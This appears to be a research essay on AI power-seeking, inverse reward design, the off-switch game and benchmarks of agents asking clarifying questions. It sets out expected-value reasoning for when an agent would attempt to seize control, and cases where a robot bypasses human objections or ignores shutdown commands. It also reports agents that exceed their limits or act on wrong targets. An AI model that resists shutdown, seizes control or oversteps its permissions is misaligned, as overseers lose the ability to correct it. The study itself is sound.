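Even if most goals favour gaining power, an agent that gains power need not take it from people. Tarsney imagines a group ordering pizza in which everyone is so deferential that any one of them could choose the toppings. Each has complete power over the pizza without taking any from the others. Agents come into conflict over power when they want different things and won't defer to each other. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents, but acknowledge that nobody yet understands formally when this happens. Thorstad adds that the theorem is about avoiding shutdown. An agent that resists shutdown may be hard to stop once it is doing harm, but this doesn't show that it would try to do harm.

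An agent may also want power without being willing to do anything to get it. Thorstad would find more money useful but wouldn't rob a bank to get it, even with no risk of being caught, because other things matter too. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems with nation-states, which seek power but don't necessarily destroy their rivals, perhaps because they give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. Gallow points out that people might be useful to an agent as well as threatening to it, depending on what it wants.

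An agent has less to lose by trying to seize control if people are unlikely to let it achieve its goal. Suppose that seizing control would guarantee the agent its goal, and that a failed attempt would leave it no chance. If the agent has a 60% chance of achieving the goal under human control, an attempt is worthwhile only if it has more than a 60% chance of success. But if people would almost never allow the goal, so that the agent's chance under their control is 1%, even an attempt with a 2% chance of success is worthwhile. It therefore matters whether training produces a goal close to the intended one.

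The same reasoning explains why Tarsney's conclusion depends on the agent's position. Most agents, whatever their goals, would have reason to seek nearly absolute power unless they already expected to do very well without it or would have to sacrifice a great deal to get it. In a world where many powerful agents and institutions limit one another, seeking power is risky, and the general argument supports few predictions. Tarsney also notes that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be a serious concern. The argument can therefore give developers good reason for caution even if it doesn't show that catastrophe is the default outcome.

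Experiments with real agents provide only indirect evidence on this premise. Szeider's agents, which had no task and few tools, didn't try to gain capabilities or keep running. The AI Scientist and the agents in Zhang and colleagues' tests did exceed their limits while working on a task. This fits the idea that agents seek resources and authority because they help with something else, so an agent needs a goal before it has a reason to seek them. These results don't show that agents that exceed their limits would try to take control away from people, because small oversteps can also come from carelessness or from misunderstanding what the user has allowed.

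## Treating an incomplete goal as a reason to ask

Much of the worry about power-seeking concerns agents that are certain of a goal nobody chose. Designers could instead build an agent that treats its stated goal as incomplete evidence of what people want. Satisficing and quantilisation limit how hard an agent pursues the stated goal, but this approach also gives the agent a reason to ask what the goal leaves out.

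### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts with an engineer who programs a robot to reach a target across dirt and grass. Her reward favours short routes and penalises grass. She never considers lava, so the reward contains no penalty for it, and a robot that takes the reward literally will drive straight through the lava.

The method assumes that Alice chose a reward that works well in the places she had in mind. The robot then reasons as follows:

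1. Work out what behaviour the stated reward produces in the training environment.
2. For each reward Alice might really care about, calculate how well that behaviour scores.
3. Use the score to estimate how likely Alice would have been to write the stated reward.
4. Combine this with the prior, the probability the robot gave each candidate at the start.
5. In a new environment, choose the route whose worst score under any plausible candidate is highest.

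The formula for the third step is

probability of the stated reward ∝ exp(β × average true score in training)

where β measures how good a designer Alice is. Suppose β is 1 and she could have written only two rewards. One sends the robot along a dirt path, and the other along an equally long path with four squares of grass. She writes the first. If each grass square really costs her a point, she had a 98% chance of writing it. If she gains a point from each, the chance was 2%. A robot that started out undecided is now 98% sure that she dislikes grass. But neither path crosses lava, so her choice reveals nothing about lava, and the robot's beliefs about it stay as they were.

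Suppose reaching the target adds 10 points and each dirt square subtracts 1. A short route crosses two dirt squares and one of lava, and a long one crosses six dirt squares. The short route scores 8 if lava is harmless and −12 if lava takes away 20 points. The long route scores 4 in both cases. The robot takes the long route because its worst case is better.

In simulations, this method helped robots avoid lava even when they had no label for it and saw each square only as a list of 50 numbers. It worked less well when the reward depended on a program that sorted squares into known terrain types, because that program could misclassify lava as the target.

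The same caution makes the robot avoid pleasant surprises, such as a pot of gold. The candidate rewards must also include the true one or something close to it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered only rewards that are weighted sums of features. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) allows any set of candidate rewards whose probabilities the robot can assign and update, but the robot still can't infer a reward missing from the set.

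Sometimes caution doesn't help a robot choose. In the rearranged room with the mat and the lamp, parking in any of the three places might earn nothing, so all three have the same worst case. If the three goals are equally likely, the best guess has an average return of 2.7. A robot that could ask first without reducing its return would average 7.6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected such follow-up questions to be essential, but left them for later work.

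### Assistance games and the off switch

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) provides a framework for these exchanges, and the framework is now usually called an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward's parameters. The robot therefore benefits from finding out what the human wants, and the human benefits from making it clear. For example, someone who wants the robot to park under a lamp might walk over to the lamp to show it where, even if doing nothing would be quicker.

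Solving these games is hard because the robot has to plan for everything it might come to believe. Most earlier work had around ten possible reward parameters or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (2025) scaled the approach to about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals in a Minecraft-like building task. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives exact solutions for problems in which a single step can settle the robot's uncertainty. For repeated games, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) presents efficient algorithms that guarantee about 63% of the best score in the long run, and proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false.

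*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the problem to one decision. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human allow it or switch the robot off. Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 70% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 30% chance of being worth −20, while the human knows which value is correct.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Average |
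|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −20 | 1 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let the human decide | 10 | 0 | 7 |

Letting the human decide is worth 6 points more than the next best choice. If the human always chooses correctly, the general formula is

gain from deferring = the smaller of (chance of good × average benefit) and (chance of bad × average harm)

Here the gain is 6, the smaller of 7 and 6. It is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out good or bad. The robot defers because the human's choice carries information about what the human wants, so it doesn't need to value obedience. If lightning were equally likely to switch the robot off whether the action was good or bad, waiting for it would have no such benefit.

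### When deference breaks down

The gain from deferring shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If the chance of harm falls from 30% to 1%, acting at once is worth 9.7 points and deferring is worth 9.9. If consulting the human takes away half a point, the robot will do so only if the chance of harm is above 2.5%.

This is reasonable if the robot's confidence is justified. A designer could keep the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants, but it would be less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, average value was highest when the robot's uncertainty matched the evidence. Making the robot more willing to defer reduced this value more when it had more actions to choose from.

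Human mistakes also weaken the case for deferring. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice 10% of the time. At a 30% chance of harm, deferring is still worth 5.7, compared with 1 for acting. At a 1% chance, deferring is worth 8.9 and acting 9.7, so the robot does better by bypassing the human. People would sometimes want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But a robot that wrongly classes an adult's objection as a mistake would bypass the adult for the same reason.

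A wrong prior can lead a robot to disregard attempts to stop it. If an action is good under every reward the robot considers possible, the robot has to interpret any attempt to stop it as an error. More evidence can't correct this, because Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows that an agent with an error in its model of the reward, such as a plus sign in place of a minus, may ignore a command to shut down.

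One reply is to give the robot a much broader set of possible rewards, but considering all of them would take far too much computation. Another is to make obedience to shutdown a separate rule that task rewards can't outweigh, like the limit on hitting the painter's ladder. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) supports this indirectly by proving that no single reward function can make an agent meet five standard criteria for accepting correction across a class of environments that includes chances to tamper with the reward. The proof doesn't rule out meeting them with a separate rule.

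A deeper objection is that a robot can't separate what people value from the mistakes they make by observing behaviour alone. Someone who always leaves a building by the left door may prefer that door and choose well, or prefer the right door and always choose badly, and watching for longer won't show which. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either, because absurd explanations can be about as simple as the sensible one. The robot therefore needs some assumption about how people's choices relate to their values, and it can't learn that assumption from their choices.

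People understand one another by making assumptions, for example that someone who sincerely says they want coffee usually does. These assumptions don't have to be perfect. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out how far a person's behaviour can depart from each of three standard models before a robot draws wrong conclusions about their reward. But somebody still has to judge whether real people stay within those limits.

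Language models can also help fill in an incomplete goal, since they have learned a great deal about what people value. In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024), a co-author of both the inverse reward design and off-switch papers, describes an old worry that a robot told to clean a room would destroy a house of cards. A current model can infer that the owner probably cares about it. Dragan's newer worry is that developers have no reliable way to make a model optimise for what it has learned about people's values. Asking the model doesn't settle the matter, because its answer can depend on the wording. In Dragan's example, a model was asked about a plan to make people merely think they were happy. It rejected the plan when asked for "yes or no" and an explanation, but accepted it when asked only for "yes or no".

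### Recognising a gap without asking about it

Language models can also recognise that a question is ambiguous and still answer it without asking for clarification. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten models on 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. Most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when told to judge whether they were ambiguous. But when simply given the questions, the models nearly always answered, and none asked for clarification on more than about 5% of the ambiguous ones.

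Some of this recognition was probably a bias towards the word "ambiguous", because the models also called many clear questions ambiguous. The models are also old now, with GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the strongest. Su and Cardie suggest that training rewards direct answers and so teaches models not to reveal their doubts. When Liu and colleagues gave agents the task "xxxx", the agents similarly noted that the task was missing and acted anyway.

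Some gaps are harder to notice than the one in the question about Annie. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) points out that competing interpretations are present in an ambiguous request, while nothing in the text shows that a fact is missing. A model can guess the fact without any sign that it has done so, and later steps then build on the guess.

In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed details such as a time period or a technical term from research questions, then gave the questions to three research agents, which search for sources and write long reports. Most often, the agents showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and continued. Their citations were about as accurate as with the full questions, but their reports fitted those questions less well. Reports with stated assumptions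 lost more quality than the others in three of four comparisons, perhaps because the agents noticed mainly the larger gaps. Even so, a stated assumption lets the reader see what went wrong.

Newer agents ask more, but still not often. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users. On information tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model asked in more than 5%. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that, in ordinary use, its coding agent paused to ask questions during complex tasks more often than people interrupted it. This comparison doesn't show how many necessary questions the agent failed to ask.

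### How much asking helps

Agents that ask questions often recover much of the performance they lose when details are missing. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) shortened 500 descriptions of software problems and had another model play the user, with access to the originals. Claude Sonnet 4 could tell complete descriptions from shortened ones with 89% accuracy, but no model asked for help unless the prompt told it to. Requiring models to ask questions raised success rates by up to a relative 74%. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full descriptions, though it took about 75 steps instead of 65.

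Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, let agents decide for themselves whether to ask. They deleted one or two important details from tasks that required agents to use several software tools, and counted a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded:

| Model | Attempts with a question | Solved, unable to ask | Solved, able to ask | Solved with full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
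| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% | 74% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 46% | 72% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% | 71% | 87% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% | 65% | 93% |

The three scores are 100% because the researchers kept only tasks that these three models could solve with full instructions. The same models behaved differently on software repairs. Gemini 3 Flash never asked, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of attempts and gained nothing, and GPT-5.2 asked in 81% and its score rose from 69% to 91%.

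*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) found a larger shortfall. With full information, models solved 86% to 91% of database tasks and 64% to 88% of software tasks. When details were missing and the models had to decide when to ask a person for them, the best scores were 38% on database tasks and 12% on software tasks. GPT models usually started work without asking. Gemini asked more on the database tasks, but its questions were often too broad.

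The benefit of asking also depends on what is missing. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four harnesses on 48 tasks, with different parts of the instructions left vague or removed. Nobody answered the agents' questions in any of the 20,160 runs. The researchers instead estimated the effect of answers by assuming that any run in which the agent asked a question would have gone as well as runs with full instructions.

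| What was missing | Finished the task | Followed the rules | Did both | Did both, if someone had answered (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context, such as which file to use | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| The rules | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

An agent with no goal soon gets stuck and has a reason to ask, but one that lacks only the rules can finish the job, so nothing prompts it to ask. The scores in the last row partly reflect the test's design, which judged agents by rules nobody had told them and gave them tools that broke those rules. But real users also leave limits unstated. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) gave coding agents vague instructions for managing computer systems and found consistent cases of agents acting on the wrong target or doing more than the user intended.

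The harness also affected how often agents asked. They asked in 26.6% of incomplete tasks with one harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three. A developer may therefore be able to change how often an agent asks without retraining the model.

### Which questions are worth the user's time

An agent that asked about everything would miss less, but it would leave the user with much of the work. Pu and colleagues varied what they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 about its user's availability. Over 300 attempts, it asked 124 questions when told the user was very busy, 186 when told nothing about availability, and 266 when told the user was waiting to help. The gains in a score for partial progress were 16.7, 23.3 and 25.6 percentage points, so the 80 extra questions in the last case added only 2.3 points.

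A question is worth asking only if the answer could change what the agent does. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, measured this exactly for 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers. They scored each plan from 0 for the best possible plan to 1 for one that nobody could carry out. The cost of not knowing a fact is then

the smallest value, over all plans, of the larger of (loss if the fact is true) and (loss if it is false)

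In one task, an agent schedules rides for two vehicles. It doesn't know that vehicle 1 has to be back by 10:00 rather than 11:40, and the loss from not knowing this is 0.353. It also doesn't know that vehicle 2 has to be back by 10:40, but this causes no loss because the same plan is best either way. The loss also depends on what else the agent knows. When only one fact is still hidden, the loss is only 0.007 if that fact is vehicle 1's deadline, but it is 0.141, up from 0, if that fact is a 25-minute limit on each ride.

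The four models tested were poor at telling which facts mattered. They uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that did and 32% to 41% of similar facts that didn't. Their first plans were impossible to carry out in 58% to 98% of tasks, compared with 5% to 28% when they had all the facts from the start. The test was stricter than most conversations, because the person holding the facts would not answer a general question such as "any other constraints?"

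The questions in *PersonaCUABench* were also often badly chosen. Of 609 questions, 24% concerned something the user had left out, 53% concerned something the user had already said, and the rest were irrelevant. Even a relevant question could be unhelpful. One agent asked which year the user meant, and all four simulated users chose 2025 or 2026, although the website had data only for 2024. If the agent had checked the website first, it could have asked whether 2024 would do.

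Training can reduce the number of questions a model needs to ask. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a model trained to ask about things that affect a software task and that the user is likely to know. It matched GPT-5's success rate of 36.8% while asking an average of 3.0 questions, compared with GPT-5's 5.1.

A simulated user answered those questions, and real people may be less helpful. Tang and colleagues had 19 people answer a planning agent's questions in 79 sessions. After the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of the people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of an ordinary simulated user's replies. Even so, after up to two revisions, fewer than 8% of the plans in the human sessions were still impossible to carry out. Revision works well when someone can reject a bad plan before anyone acts on it, but an agent that has already deleted files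 may not get a second attempt.
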